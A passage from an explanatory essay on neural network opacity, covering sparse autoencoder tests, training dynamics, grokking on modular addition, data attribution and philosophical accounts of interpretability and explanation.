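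Then they turned to real language models, where the true features are unknown. They gave each candidate feature a random direction and allowed training to move it only slightly, so that its cosine similarity with the starting direction (1 for the same direction, 0 for a perpendicular one) never fell below 0.8. These are their headline scores:

| Test | Fully trained | Kept near a random start |
|---|---|---|
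| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well a written description predicts when a feature is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well a single feature identifies a concept, such as the language of a text | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A good score on these tests is therefore not enough to show that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. With tens of thousands of candidate features, some will match a concept by chance.

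A limit of 0.8 leaves some room for learning, since 36% of a direction's squared length can still come from training. When Korznikov and colleagues didn't let the directions move at all, most scores dropped further, with the share of variance explained, for example, falling to 0.58. Shi and colleagues mention a stricter test by Makelov and colleagues, which measures whether editing a few features can reproduce a specific change in the model's behaviour. Trained autoencoders did clearly better on it than those with frozen random directions. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the tests, not judging the method as a whole.

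### Features without a human name

Even with a perfect list of directions, someone would still have to work out what each one means. *Position* (De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), a paper on models that analyse measurements over time, gives an example of what Facchini and Termine call semantic opacity. In the example, an engineer monitors a machine and thinks in terms of overheating, thermal stress and wear. A model that predicts failures might update its internal numbers by a simple linear rule. She could follow the rule easily and still not know how the numbers relate to overheating, thermal stress or wear.

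Boge argues that opacity about what a network has learned (what-opacity) is independent of opacity about how it works (how-opacity), because researchers can study either one while ignoring the other. For example, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked how much information each layer of a network held about the network's input and about the correct answer during training. The input was an arrangement of dots on a sphere, which could have represented almost anything for their purposes.

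By contrast, Chang and colleagues trained a network to recognise the traces of a hypothetical new particle in simulated data, then removed the information about one physical quantity at a time to see how much worse the network performed. For one version of the particle, removing the mass alone left the network unable to tell the traces apart. For another, they also had to remove a quantity related to the angles at which particles fly out. They could therefore identify which physical quantities the network relied on without examining its weights.

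But Chang and colleagues knew which quantities to try, because physicists already had concepts for them. Boge worries about networks used to find patterns in data from phenomena nobody understands yet. Such a network might predict correctly by relying on a quantity that no theory contains, and physicists could hardly test for it. He thinks conventional simulations avoid this problem because scientists build their own concepts into them.

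A sparse autoencoder finds features without anyone specifying which concepts to look for, but a person or a language model still has to describe those features, and will use concepts that people already have. A feature that matches none of these concepts may end up with a misleading label or no label at all.

People may still be able to learn some of these features. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human player. In a 2023 paper, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its activations for directions that corresponded to concepts in its play. They kept those that seemed to be missing from human games and that another network could learn from examples. Then they gave four top grandmasters positions that illustrated the concepts, showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and tested them on new positions. All four found more of AlphaZero's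 moves than they had before seeing the solutions.

Four players are a very small sample, and a grandmaster may learn to find a move without being able to explain the idea behind it. These players were also among the best in the world, and they knew the rules of the game completely. A doctor trying to learn an unfamiliar concept from the mole network would have a harder time, since nobody could show her the equivalent of a winning position to prove that the concept was worth learning.

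## Why is it hard to say how training produced the model?

Even if researchers could describe every feature in the mole network, they might not know why training on those photographs produced these features and not others. Søgaard calls this training-opacity. Stein and Raidl use a broader term, learning opacity, for anything about the course of training that people don't understand, including why one training run settles quickly while another never does, and why a network that fits its training data perfectly can still do well on new data.

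The rule that changes the weights is short, and researchers choose it, so the difficulty must come from applying it many times. Stein and Raidl therefore treat training as a dynamical system, meaning something whose state changes over time according to a rule. The state is the full list of weights, the rule is gradient descent, and the training data are the environment. They argue that training has three properties that also make many natural systems hard to understand: sensitivity to the starting point, feedback, and sensitivity to the surroundings.

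### Sensitivity to the starting weights

Biologists use a formula called the logistic map to model how a population changes from one generation to the next. If *x* is the population as a share of the largest possible size, and the growth rate is 4, it reads

$$x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1 - x_n)$$

A population that starts at 0.51 is at 0.530 after ten generations. One that starts at 0.52 is at 0.996.

This kind of sensitivity limits what a meteorologist can learn from a failed forecast. She can't measure the atmosphere exactly, so she doesn't know whether to blame her equations or her measurements, and slightly better measurements might even give her a worse forecast. Researchers who train networks don't have this problem. Stein and Raidl point out that the training program is itself an exact description of how the weights change. Anyone who has the program, its settings and the data has a complete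 record, and can repeat the run and stop at any step to look at the weights. (Rounding differences between computers can still matter.)

Researchers often can't tell how a training run will go before they start it. They often lack what Stein and Raidl call pragmatic understanding, the ability to foresee the rough consequences of a choice without calculating them and to use this to get the behaviour they want. One such choice is how widely to spread the random starting weights. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio compared two strategies that differed only in the range of the random numbers, and for one kind of unit the test error differed by up to 12 percentage points. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues trained the same network from two different spreads, and training converged with only one of them.

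These results don't show quite the same sensitivity as the logistic map. A wider spread rescales all the starting weights at once, which is a much bigger change than moving one number from 0.51 to 0.52. Stein and Raidl acknowledge that whether it counts as small is disputable. Both teams also found their better strategies by calculating how signals grow or shrink as they pass through the layers, so theory has already replaced some of the guesswork.

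### Weights that depend on one another

In the lamp network, gradient descent moved the weight on unit B from −1 towards −2. This was easy to follow because all the other parameters already had their final values. Suppose the weight on unit A is also wrong, at 0.5 instead of 1. With both switches up, the output is 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 0, which is correct, so gradient descent changes neither weight. With one switch up, the output is 0.5 instead of 1, and a step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises A's weight to 0.6. But then the network returns 0.2 when both switches are up. The next step on that case lowers B's weight to −1.04 and A's weight back to 0.52.

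The right step for each weight depends on the current values of the others, and every step changes those values. Stein and Raidl compare this to predators and prey, where the number of prey limits how often each predator eats, and each meal reduces that number.

Feedback makes it hard to find a formula that gives the weights at step 10,000 without computing the first 9,999 steps. Stein and Raidl suggest that this may be why researchers have no workable theory of how individual weights change in realistic networks and have to rely on experiments. The complete record of training is only a partial substitute for a theory, because it describes one run, and researchers need statistics to generalise to other runs. Stein and Raidl cite a 2024 analysis by Herrmann and colleagues, which found that such experiments often favour the result the researchers want, measure little besides performance, and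 use poorly defined concepts. Other researchers have tried and failed to reproduce some of the experiments' findings.

### Sensitivity to the data and their order

A network has to be sensitive to its training data to learn from them, but people can't always see which differences in the data matter. In 2017 Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang made a change to a single training image that was too slight for people to see, and the retrained network reversed its predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

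The order of the training examples can matter too. In 2009 Bengio and colleagues trained a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart, and first showed it only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. How well it later classified new shapes depended on how long it had trained on only these easier ones. Stein and Raidl conclude that sensitivity to the data also limits pragmatic understanding. This sensitivity might prevent general explanations as well, if an account of how training went on one dataset fails on another, but they know of no study that has tested this.

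Søgaard thinks that learning from examples in sequence is enough to make a model training-opaque. For example, a model might have one parameter that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each new example. If the examples are 4 and then 8, the parameter moves to 2 and then to 5. If they come in the opposite order, it moves to 4 and stays there. A model that takes the average of the examples gets 6 in either order.

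Anyone with the data can recompute any percentage in a Naive Bayes classifier, just as they could an average, because the percentages come from counts. This is true even if there are a million of them. So size alone does not make a model training-opaque, although Søgaard thinks it is enough to make one inference-opaque. In his view, even a neural network with only two parameters is training-opaque, because each parameter may depend on millions of examples processed in an order that nobody recorded. He makes an exception for algorithms that process examples one at a time but always reach the same result, such as ID5R, which builds decision trees.

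But if someone kept the order, it is easy to retrace how the halfway model got to 5. Developers can keep it, as Biderman and colleagues did for the Pythia models. So Søgaard's two-parameter network seems to be opaque either because the record is lost or because it is too long to follow. In the second case size matters after all, though the relevant size is the length of the training history. Stein and Raidl's problem remains even when the record is complete.

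### A network that learned clock arithmetic

Researchers have explained the training of some very small networks. The best-studied ones learn modular addition, which is how people add hours on a clock, where five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a clock with 113 hours. They trained a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the kind of network behind chatbots, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. Every training step used all the training pairs, so their order had no effect.

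The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on pairs it hadn't seen. It seemed to have memorised the answers. But after about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late generalisation grokking.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out what the network had learned. It places each number *a* on a circle, at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. To add two angles, it uses an identity from school trigonometry:

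$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

A similar identity holds for the sine. The network then gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is 1 if *c* is correct and lower otherwise.

With a single circle, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles with different frequencies. If all five count equally, an answer that is 8 too high does this badly:

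| Frequency *k* | Correct answer | Answer 8 too high |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 |

The network did much worse when the researchers removed any of these five frequencies from its output, but slightly better when they removed everything else.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could go back and measure how much the network had relied on them at each stage of training. The network spent the first 1,400 passes memorising. Over the next 8,000, the trigonometric method gradually took shape, although accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. Accuracy jumped only after that, when the network lost the memorised answers. They attribute this to weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every training step. The trigonometric method needs smaller weights than the memorised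 answers do, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never generalised.

This explains how training produced the network, but only in hindsight, since the measurements depend on knowing which frequencies the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict when the jump will happen. A programmer would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the result was 113 or more, but the network uses a method based on cosines, which provided the low loss and small weights that training rewarded.

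### Clocks and pizzas

Similar networks may not even learn the same method. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes networks trained to add on a clock with 59 hours. Some seemed to use the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which the paper calls the Clock. Others used a method it calls the Pizza, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle instead of adding their angles.

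On an ordinary clock face, for example, the midpoints between 1 and 3 and between 12 and 4 both lie in the direction of 2. The midpoint between 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and their midpoints are all on one line through the centre. The network only has to identify which line a midpoint is on. This takes absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs, whereas the Clock has to multiply its inputs.

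The Pizza fails if the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock. The midpoint of 5 and 11 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 6 and 12, although on the clock the first pair adds up to 4 and the second to 6. The network avoids this problem by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. In one network, accuracy was 33% with a single circle and 91% with three.

Networks of both kinds got every test pair right. Which method appeared depended on the width of the network and on how much it could use attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer combine information from different positions in its input. As Zhong and colleagues gradually increased the role of attention, the networks switched abruptly from the Pizza to the Clock. Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task arranged the numbers in clean circles,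 and only 6–12% of those with two to four layers did.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different methods. They downloaded two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and analysed all the neurons with the same frequency together, instead of one by one. They found that the Clock network contains the same disc of midpoints as the Pizza network. They conclude that both networks use the same algorithm and that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, doesn't arise in practice. They also point to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), which finds a single divide-and-conquer algorithm in all these kinds of network.

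The networks' outputs still differ measurably. The Pizza network's score for the correct answer depends strongly on how far apart the two numbers are, while the Clock network's depends on this much less. So the disagreement is partly about how much detail the description of an algorithm should include, and partly about steps that nobody had fully explained. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues had checked what one layer of the Pizza does by trying every possible input, but had not worked out how the layer does it. Since experts can disagree about networks this small with all the weights in front of them, larger models will probably be even harder to agree on.

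Sometimes a network's method looks strange only because researchers are analysing it with the wrong mathematics. Networks that had learned modular multiplication seemed to use almost every frequency, which suggested that their algorithm was harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the networks turn multiplication into addition. On a clock with 7 hours, for example, 2 is the same as 3² and 4 is the same as 3⁴, so 2 × 4 can be worked out by adding the exponents, which gives 3⁶, or 1. When the researchers analysed the networks in terms of these exponents, a few clean frequencies appeared.

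*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made progress on where the frequencies come from, using networks with 512 hidden units and a clock with 23 hours. Each unit's random starting weights contain a little of all 11 possible frequencies. The paper proves, mainly for a simplified version of the network, that one frequency grows exponentially faster than the others and takes over the unit. This is the frequency that starts out strongest and with its input and output weights best aligned. A different random start would give many units a different frequency, but the network as a whole would still cover all 11 and solve the task in the same way. So in this case researchers can explain how the starting weights affect the trained network.

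### Tracing an answer back to the training data

Nobody has an explanation like this for a large language model. Many researchers work on a narrower problem called training data attribution, which means identifying the training documents responsible for a particular answer. The obvious test is to remove a document, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes, but this is far too expensive for a large model.

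The usual substitute is an influence function, which estimates how the answer would change if one training document had counted slightly more. Barez and colleagues give the formula as

$$I = -\,\nabla M^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L$$

Here ∇*L* is the gradient of the document's loss, which measures how that loss changes with each weight. The Hessian *H* describes how the total loss curves around the current weights, and multiplying the gradient by the inverse of *H* estimates how far the weights would move. ∇*M* measures how much that move would affect the answer. *H* has one entry for every pair of weights, so for a model with a billion weights it has a billion billion entries, and researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where no small change to the weights would lower the loss, which is rarely true.

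These estimates can find connections that a text search would miss. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model translated into Chinese a story about playing frisbee with a dog, and the influential training text was a bilingual account of a pop star's career. The account had nothing to do with dogs, but it may have helped the model learn to translate.

Checking whether such results are correct is harder. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, therefore built a test with known answers. They trained a small language model further on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, so only the documents that stated a fact could have taught it to the model. A method called TRAK found about 90% of these documents when each fact appeared in one document, but fewer than 10% when each appeared in 50. Another leading method,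 EK-FAC, dropped from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test questions brought TRAK's score close to zero. A simple keyword search did well throughout, although the invented names made the right documents unusually easy to find this way.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to two design choices. First, the methods average over the whole document, although the evidence for a fact is usually in a few tokens. Second, the standard loss produces a gradient proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct token. If the model has learned a fact and *p* is 0.99, this factor shrinks the trace of that fact to a hundredth. Using a loss without the factor, and counting only the highest-scoring tokens, raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. Such a large improvement from simple changes suggests that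 the earlier results of these methods deserve some suspicion.

Better estimates won't solve every problem, because each document's effect depends on the others. Barez and colleagues describe a study by Borkar and colleagues in which adding one person's details to the training data made a model memorise about 7.5 times as much of other people's details. Removing some people's details could also increase memorisation of those that remained. Søgaard adds that two networks with different starting weights will be influenced by different examples, even if they are trained on the same data in the same order. An attribution that is right for one training run may therefore be wrong for another. Attributions also don't directly show developers what to do. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the examples that influenced a model most in the past may not be the best ones to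 train it on next, and that the distinctive use of attribution is to explain why.

### What researchers can predict anyway

Stein and Raidl conclude that some of this opacity may be irreducible. Sensitivity to the starting weights and the data, and feedback between the weights, are part of how networks learn, so removing them would mean a different kind of learning.

That the properties can't be removed doesn't mean that people can't understand their effects. Even the logistic map with a growth rate of 4 has an exact solution, which gives any generation directly from the first:

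$$x_n = \sin^2\!\left(2^n \arcsin\sqrt{x_0}\right)$$

A biologist would get little use out of the formula, since she can't measure *x*₀ precisely enough. But researchers who train a network know its starting weights exactly. They lack a formula, and Stein and Raidl haven't shown that no useful one exists. He et al. found something close to one for modular addition. It seems much less likely that anybody will find one for the individual weights of a model trained on trillions of tokens of human writing, which lacks the neat structure of clock arithmetic.

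Less detailed descriptions are more promising, and Stein and Raidl themselves recommend looking for the right level of detail. The best-known examples are scaling laws, which Barez and colleagues note let developers predict a language model's overall loss before training it. With each tenfold increase in computing power, the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks by roughly the same percentage. Developers can therefore measure the trend on small models and extend it to a large one without knowing what any weight will be. But a scaling law may summarise what happens without giving a complete causal mechanism, as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*.

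Scaling laws are much less helpful for predicting what a model will be able to do than for predicting its overall loss, because some abilities appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. Researchers have made some progress. In 2024, Snell and colleagues trained small models further on a task and used the results to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power could do it. In 2025, Van der Wal and colleagues found that abilities usually emerge at similar stages of training in runs with different random starts, though a few runs differed substantially.

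The internal structure of networks shows a similar mixture of regularity and exceptions. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity of networks that learn modular addition and cites seven studies that report it, but in one of them, by Zhong and colleagues, most of the networks didn't form clean circles. Researchers have also found internal changes that come before a new ability, such as the formation of the trigonometric method in the network with 113 hours. But according to Barez and colleagues, researchers have found nearly all of these changes by looking back at completed runs and haven't yet shown that they can use them to predict a major new ability.

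## What would count as understanding a model?

Researchers can explain how the small network for clock arithmetic adds two numbers, so it seems fair to say that they understand it, but nobody would say the same of Kimi K3. Cases in between, such as ARC's 432-parameter network, are harder to judge. Researchers can describe some of that network's units but not the whole, so whether they understand it depends on what understanding requires.

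Beisbart and Räz think philosophers can help because philosophers were debating explanation and understanding long before machine learning existed. They propose four tasks for philosophers: clarifying what "interpretability" means, saying why it is valuable, building frameworks that sort its different kinds, and working out what people can reasonably expect of it. The last task includes asking how far interpretability depends on the audience and whether an explanation has to be strictly true.

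### One word for several goals

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton complained that researchers often called models interpretable without defining the word. He found that they used it for several distinct ideas, which he divided into transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how a model works. A post-hoc explanation gives useful information about a trained model, often without showing how it works.

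Lipton then distinguished three forms of transparency:

- **Simulatability:** a person can take in the whole model and work through its calculations in a reasonable time.
- **Decomposability:** every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it will always arrive at a single solution.

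A model can have one of these properties without the others. Burrell's spam filter is decomposable because each weight belongs to a word, but it has too many weights for anyone to take in at once. The lamp network is easy to simulate, but its hidden units mean nothing to readers until they work out what the units do.

Post-hoc explanations include maps of the pixels that mattered most, lists of similar cases, and sentences written by a second model. Lipton points out that people are interpretable only through post-hoc explanations. A dermatologist can say that she suspects melanoma because the border is irregular, but she can't describe what her brain did, and the process that produced her explanation may differ from the one that produced her suspicion.

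The common claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks may be true or false, depending on what "interpretable" means. Linear models have more algorithmic transparency. But Lipton notes that they often need heavily processed inputs to match a deep network's accuracy, which may make it hard to say what each input stands for. Ten years later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability ill-defined and relies on Lipton's three forms of transparency.

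Beisbart and Räz compare two definitions of interpretability from computer science. Leilani Gilpin and colleagues define its goal as describing the inside of a system in a way people can understand. James Murdoch and colleagues define it as extracting relevant knowledge about relationships in the data or learned by the model. Suppose a dermatologist studies a network's outputs for thousands of photographs and discovers that a certain shade of blue often goes with melanoma. That would count as interpretability under Murdoch's definition, but not under Gilpin's if the dermatologist doesn't know how the network detects the shade.

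The philosopher Maya Krishnan concluded in 2020 that the search for a definition of interpretability is misguided. People want interpretability so that they can justify relying on a model, detect discrimination, or combine its output with their own judgement. They can describe all these goals without using the word, and Krishnan thinks they should pursue them directly. For instance, a hospital that worries about how the mole network performs on dark skin can test it on photographs of dark skin.

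Beisbart and Räz think this is too hasty. Understanding may be valuable in itself, and, like money, it may serve so many purposes that it is worth pursuing before anyone has settled on one. The hospital's test also lends them some support, because staff can only test for failures they have thought of. But a weaker version of Krishnan's advice still holds, which is that anyone who promises to make a model interpretable should say what people will be able to do as a result.

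### Explanations that nobody can follow

*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) distinguishes interpretability from explainability and argues that neural networks are already explainable, however large they are. Its example is an 18-layer network that assesses breast density, a risk factor for cancer, from mammograms. The network's developers trained it on 41,479 mammograms. In a hospital, it agreed with experts 94% of the time on whether tissue was dense.

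Erasmus and colleagues apply four standard philosophical accounts of explanation to this network:

| Account | What an explanation must provide | Explanation of the mammogram network |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | a valid argument from facts and at least one law | the weights, wiring and pixel values entail the label |
| Inductive-statistical | facts and statistical laws that make the outcome probable | the training procedure and data make accurate labels probable |
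| Causal-mechanical | the causal processes and interactions that led to the outcome | signals pass between units and layers until a label results |
| New mechanist | parts and activities that together produce the outcome | units, layers and signals, from the input to the label |

Erasmus and colleagues argue that any of these is still an explanation, however complex it is. An argument with a billion premises can be as valid as one with two, though it is harder to understand. They define interpretation as something people do to an explanation to get another that is easier to understand.

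A network might learn to return the absolute value of a number, so that both 3 and −3 give 3. A complete explanation uses the function *h*(*x*) = |*x*|. Someone who only cares about positive numbers can replace it with *f*(*x*) = *x*, which is simpler and gives the same results for those numbers. Erasmus and colleagues call this a local interpretation because it covers only some inputs. Other interpretations are approximate, such as a small decision tree that gives nearly the same outputs as a large network.

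Beisbart and Räz object that this distinction between the two words is arbitrary. Computer scientists work hard to make networks explainable, which would be odd if networks were explainable already. These scientists usually start with a network they don't understand, not with an explanation they find hard to follow.

Erasmus and colleagues could answer that anyone with the weights has what Beisbart himself calls a computational explanation. Much of the dispute is then about whether a list of billions of multiplications counts as an explanation. Their deductive-nomological example is doubtful here, because that account requires a law, and the weights of one network look more like a long list of facts. But both sides agree that people lack understanding, and a doctor who asked for it would not get it from the list.

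### A test for understanding one prediction

Beisbart and Räz treat interpretability and explainability as the same thing and propose to define both in terms of understanding. Philosophers distinguish understanding why something happened from objectual understanding, which is a grasp of a subject as a whole, such as a historian's understanding of the French Revolution. Beisbart and Räz suggest that interpretability may be about objectual understanding, because it includes answers to several types of question. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) observes that everyday explanations are often about what or where something is, or how it works, while scientific ones are typically about why.

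It is hard to measure how well someone understands a network as a whole, just as it is hard to measure how well a historian understands a revolution. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on open problems, reports no consensus on which account of understanding suits AI. It suggests that explaining single predictions helps people understand why the model made them ("understanding-why"), while a simplified model of the entire system gives them something closer to an understanding of the whole ("objectual understanding").

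Understanding why is easier to test, thanks to a list of abilities that Hills published in 2016. Suppose the mole network has labelled a photograph "probably melanoma". Someone who understands why should, in suitable circumstances, be able to:

1. follow another person's explanation of the label
2. explain it in her own words
3. infer the label from the reason for it
4. infer what the label would be in a similar case where the reason is slightly different
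5. give the right reason when told the label
6. give the right reason for the label in a similar case

A person who has merely memorised an explanation might manage the second and fifth, but she would probably fail the fourth and sixth.

An engineer who built the network has two explanations to work with. One is the full computation, and the other is a saliency map, which marks the pixels where a small change would most affect the output. Suppose the map marks the border of the mole.

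| Ability | With the full computation | With the saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow an explanation | any single step, but not the whole | yes |
| 2. Explain in her own words | no | yes: "the border mattered" |
| 3. Infer the label from the reason | only by running the network | no, since the same border pixels could matter for either label |
| 4. Infer the label in a similar case | only by running the network again | no |
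| 5. Give the right reason | she can print the computation | she can produce the map, but not be sure it shows the reason |
| 6. Give the right reason in a similar case | she can print another computation | she can produce another map, with the same doubt |

Each explanation gives the engineer some of the six abilities on the list, but neither gives her all of them. The computation is correct, but there is too much of it for her to work through. The map is easier to use but contains too little information, and it may not apply to similar photographs, since Lipton warns that a small change to the input can produce a very different map.

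It seems reasonable to say she has the third and fourth abilities only if she can predict the result, at least roughly, without running the network. If running it counted, a patient with the right app would have both abilities too, since he can also upload an altered photograph and read the result. She can make these predictions for the lamp network. She knows the lamp is on when exactly one switch is up, so she can answer every question on the list without a computer.

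In *Understanding: not know-how*, Sullivan argues that these abilities are the cognitive abilities that come with ordinary knowledge. Many philosophers instead regard them as know-how, like the ability to ride a bicycle. If Sullivan is right, the engineer needs knowledge of the right facts about the network more than practice.

A similar test can show whether an explanation has worked for other people. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) proposes judging an explanation by whether its audience can then answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. In one example, a system explains why it classified a bird as a cardinal by ruling out the scarlet tanager, which looks similar but has black wings. A user who understands this should expect a different answer for a similar bird with black wings.

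### Who asks which question

The engineer wants to know how the network arrived at its label, but a patient may want to know something else. The philosopher Carlos Zednik built a framework around such differences in 2019. He borrowed three levels of analysis from David Marr, who studied vision in people and machines:

| Level | Question | Answer for the mole network |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the system compute, and why does that suit its task? | it relates visible signs to the probability of melanoma |
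| Algorithmic | What steps does it use? | some layers detect edges and colours, and later ones combine them |
| Implementational | What carries out the steps physically? | circuits on a chip multiply and add numbers |

These answers are only illustrations, since nobody has fully described the algorithm of a large network of this kind. Zednik expects a model's creators to ask how it turns inputs into outputs, which the two lower levels address. A person affected by a decision is more likely to ask why, and he places that question at the computational level.

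Watson and Floridi's 2020 framework covers only explanations of single outcomes. They describe a game in which one player asks for an explanation and another offers candidates that vary in detail. The players look for a good balance of accuracy, simplicity and relevance. A list of all the weights would be accurate but far too complex. "The mole was dark" is simple, but it is irrelevant if darkness didn't affect the label.

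In a later paper, *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, Watson (2022) criticises most current tools for giving a single, final explanation. He thinks a successful explanation usually takes several rounds of questions and answers. A doctor who hears that the border mattered may then want to ask whether the colour would have been enough without it.

Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, sorts explanations by what they explain and by what they use to explain it. He separates the function, meaning the overall pattern of inputs and outputs, from the model that computes it. The two lamp networks illustrate the difference, because they compute the same function of two switches with different hidden units. Some of his types look like this when applied to moles:

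| Question | What needs explaining | What does the explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Why did this photograph get this label? | one output | the trained model |
| Why does the network do well on new photographs? | the function | the model and the training procedure |
| How does the network behave on another hospital's photographs? | the function | new data and the outputs for them |
| Which visible signs go with melanoma? | the data or the moles themselves | the function or the model |

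Räz's scheme shows that what someone wants explained doesn't determine what the explanation has to draw on. The best explanation of a patient's label could involve weights or training, even if she has no interest in either as such. Zednik's levels might encourage developers to conclude, mistakenly, that they needn't tell her about them.

Räz also disagrees with the view that every explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?". The patient might ask why she got "probably melanoma" rather than "probably harmless". A common way to answer is to find the smallest change to her photograph that would have changed the label. This method treats the network as fixed, but her complaint may be that the hospital should have used a different one. If she simply asks why she got that label, the answer can also address the choice of network.

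Beisbart and Räz were unsure whether the frameworks available in 2022 could be reconciled. The frameworks seem to fit together as parts of a procedure. Räz's types make the question precise, Zednik's levels suggest who is likely to ask it, and Watson and Floridi's framework compares the possible answers. None of them gives the engineer a way to find an answer that is both accurate and simple, or guarantees that one exists.

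### Causes or mathematics?

Philosophers also disagree about whether explanations of a model describe causes. Watson thinks they do. He imagines a model that diagnoses a patient, Jack, with a rare disease. When Jack and his doctor ask why, the software company says only that the model is very accurate. Jack and his doctor would learn more if they lowered the heart rate in his record, and nothing else, and the model's diagnosis changed. Watson would then say that the recorded heart rate caused the diagnosis.

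This explains the model, not the disease. A drug that slowed Jack's heart might change the model's prediction without curing him. Watson argues that debates about explanations have been confused because some researchers want explanations to be faithful to the model and others want them to be faithful to the world it describes.

In *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, Buijsman (2026) agrees that asking "what if?" is useful but denies that the answers describe causes within the model, because a model is an abstract mathematical object. The computer that runs it contains causes, such as electric currents, but the same model can run on many computers, and a broken chip in one of them doesn't change the model. He therefore rejects the causal-mechanical explanation that Erasmus and colleagues give of the mammogram network.

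Some explanations rely on mathematics instead of causes. A mother can't divide 23 whole strawberries equally among three children because 23 isn't divisible by 3. A mathematical explanation of a model, however, has to account for why people explain the output by the input and not the reverse, since the mathematical dependence can run both ways. For example, some tools start with a desired diagnosis and calculate the nearest input that would produce it. Buijsman bases the direction of explanation on the order of computation, because any computer running the model needs the input before it can calculate the output.

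The disagreement makes little difference to the engineer's experiments. Buijsman says the easiest way to find out what a changed input would do is usually to run the model on it, and Watson would have her do the same. Buijsman's view matters more for explanations that don't follow the steps of any particular model.

One of his examples is a conflict between three definitions of fairness. A test for carriers of a disease might be expected to flag the same share of women as of men, to catch the same share of carriers in both groups, and to clear the same share of non-carriers in both groups. If *b* is the share of carriers in a group, *t* the share of carriers the test flags, and *n* the share of non-carriers it clears, then the share of the group that it flags is

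$$bt + (1-b)(1-n)$$

Suppose 20% of women and 10% of men are carriers, and that in both groups the test flags 90% of carriers (*t*) and clears 90% of non-carriers (*n*). The test then flags 26% of women and 18% of men. If the groups have different shares of carriers but the same *t* and *n*, the test can flag the same percentage of each group only if *t* = 1 − *n*. It would then flag carriers and non-carriers at the same rate, which makes it useless for telling them apart.

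This holds for both a short questionnaire and a network with trillions of parameters. Someone who follows the argument also has Hills's fourth ability, because she can work out that the test would flag 22% of men if 15% were carriers. So people can fully understand why an opaque model has a certain property, even though they can't explain any of its individual predictions.

### More than one way to take a network apart

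Beisbart and Räz note that philosophers of explanation have mostly studied explanations that scientists had already found. In machine learning, philosophers have a chance to influence research while it is going on, provided they write for researchers. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg, Søgaard and colleagues, 2025) makes the case to researchers directly.

Williams and colleagues first question the idea that a network has one true set of parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without assuming that only one of these is the real mechanism. When a larger sparse autoencoder splits a feature into several narrower ones, researchers often take this as a sign that they haven't found the true features yet. Williams and colleagues reply that both sets of features may be useful for different purposes. They would judge a way of dividing up a network by how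 well it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

This pluralism makes feature splitting less worrying, but it doesn't justify every odd result. The feature for words beginning with S that stayed inactive on "short" would mislead anyone who used its label to make predictions. A division of the network can therefore be wrong by the standard Williams and colleagues propose, even if there is no single correct one.

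They also want researchers to stop treating the study of behaviour as inferior to the study of mechanisms, since careful tests of behaviour can reveal which mechanism a model uses. With the lamp networks, for example, a researcher can tell the network that counts switches from the other one by setting both dimmers halfway, without looking inside either.

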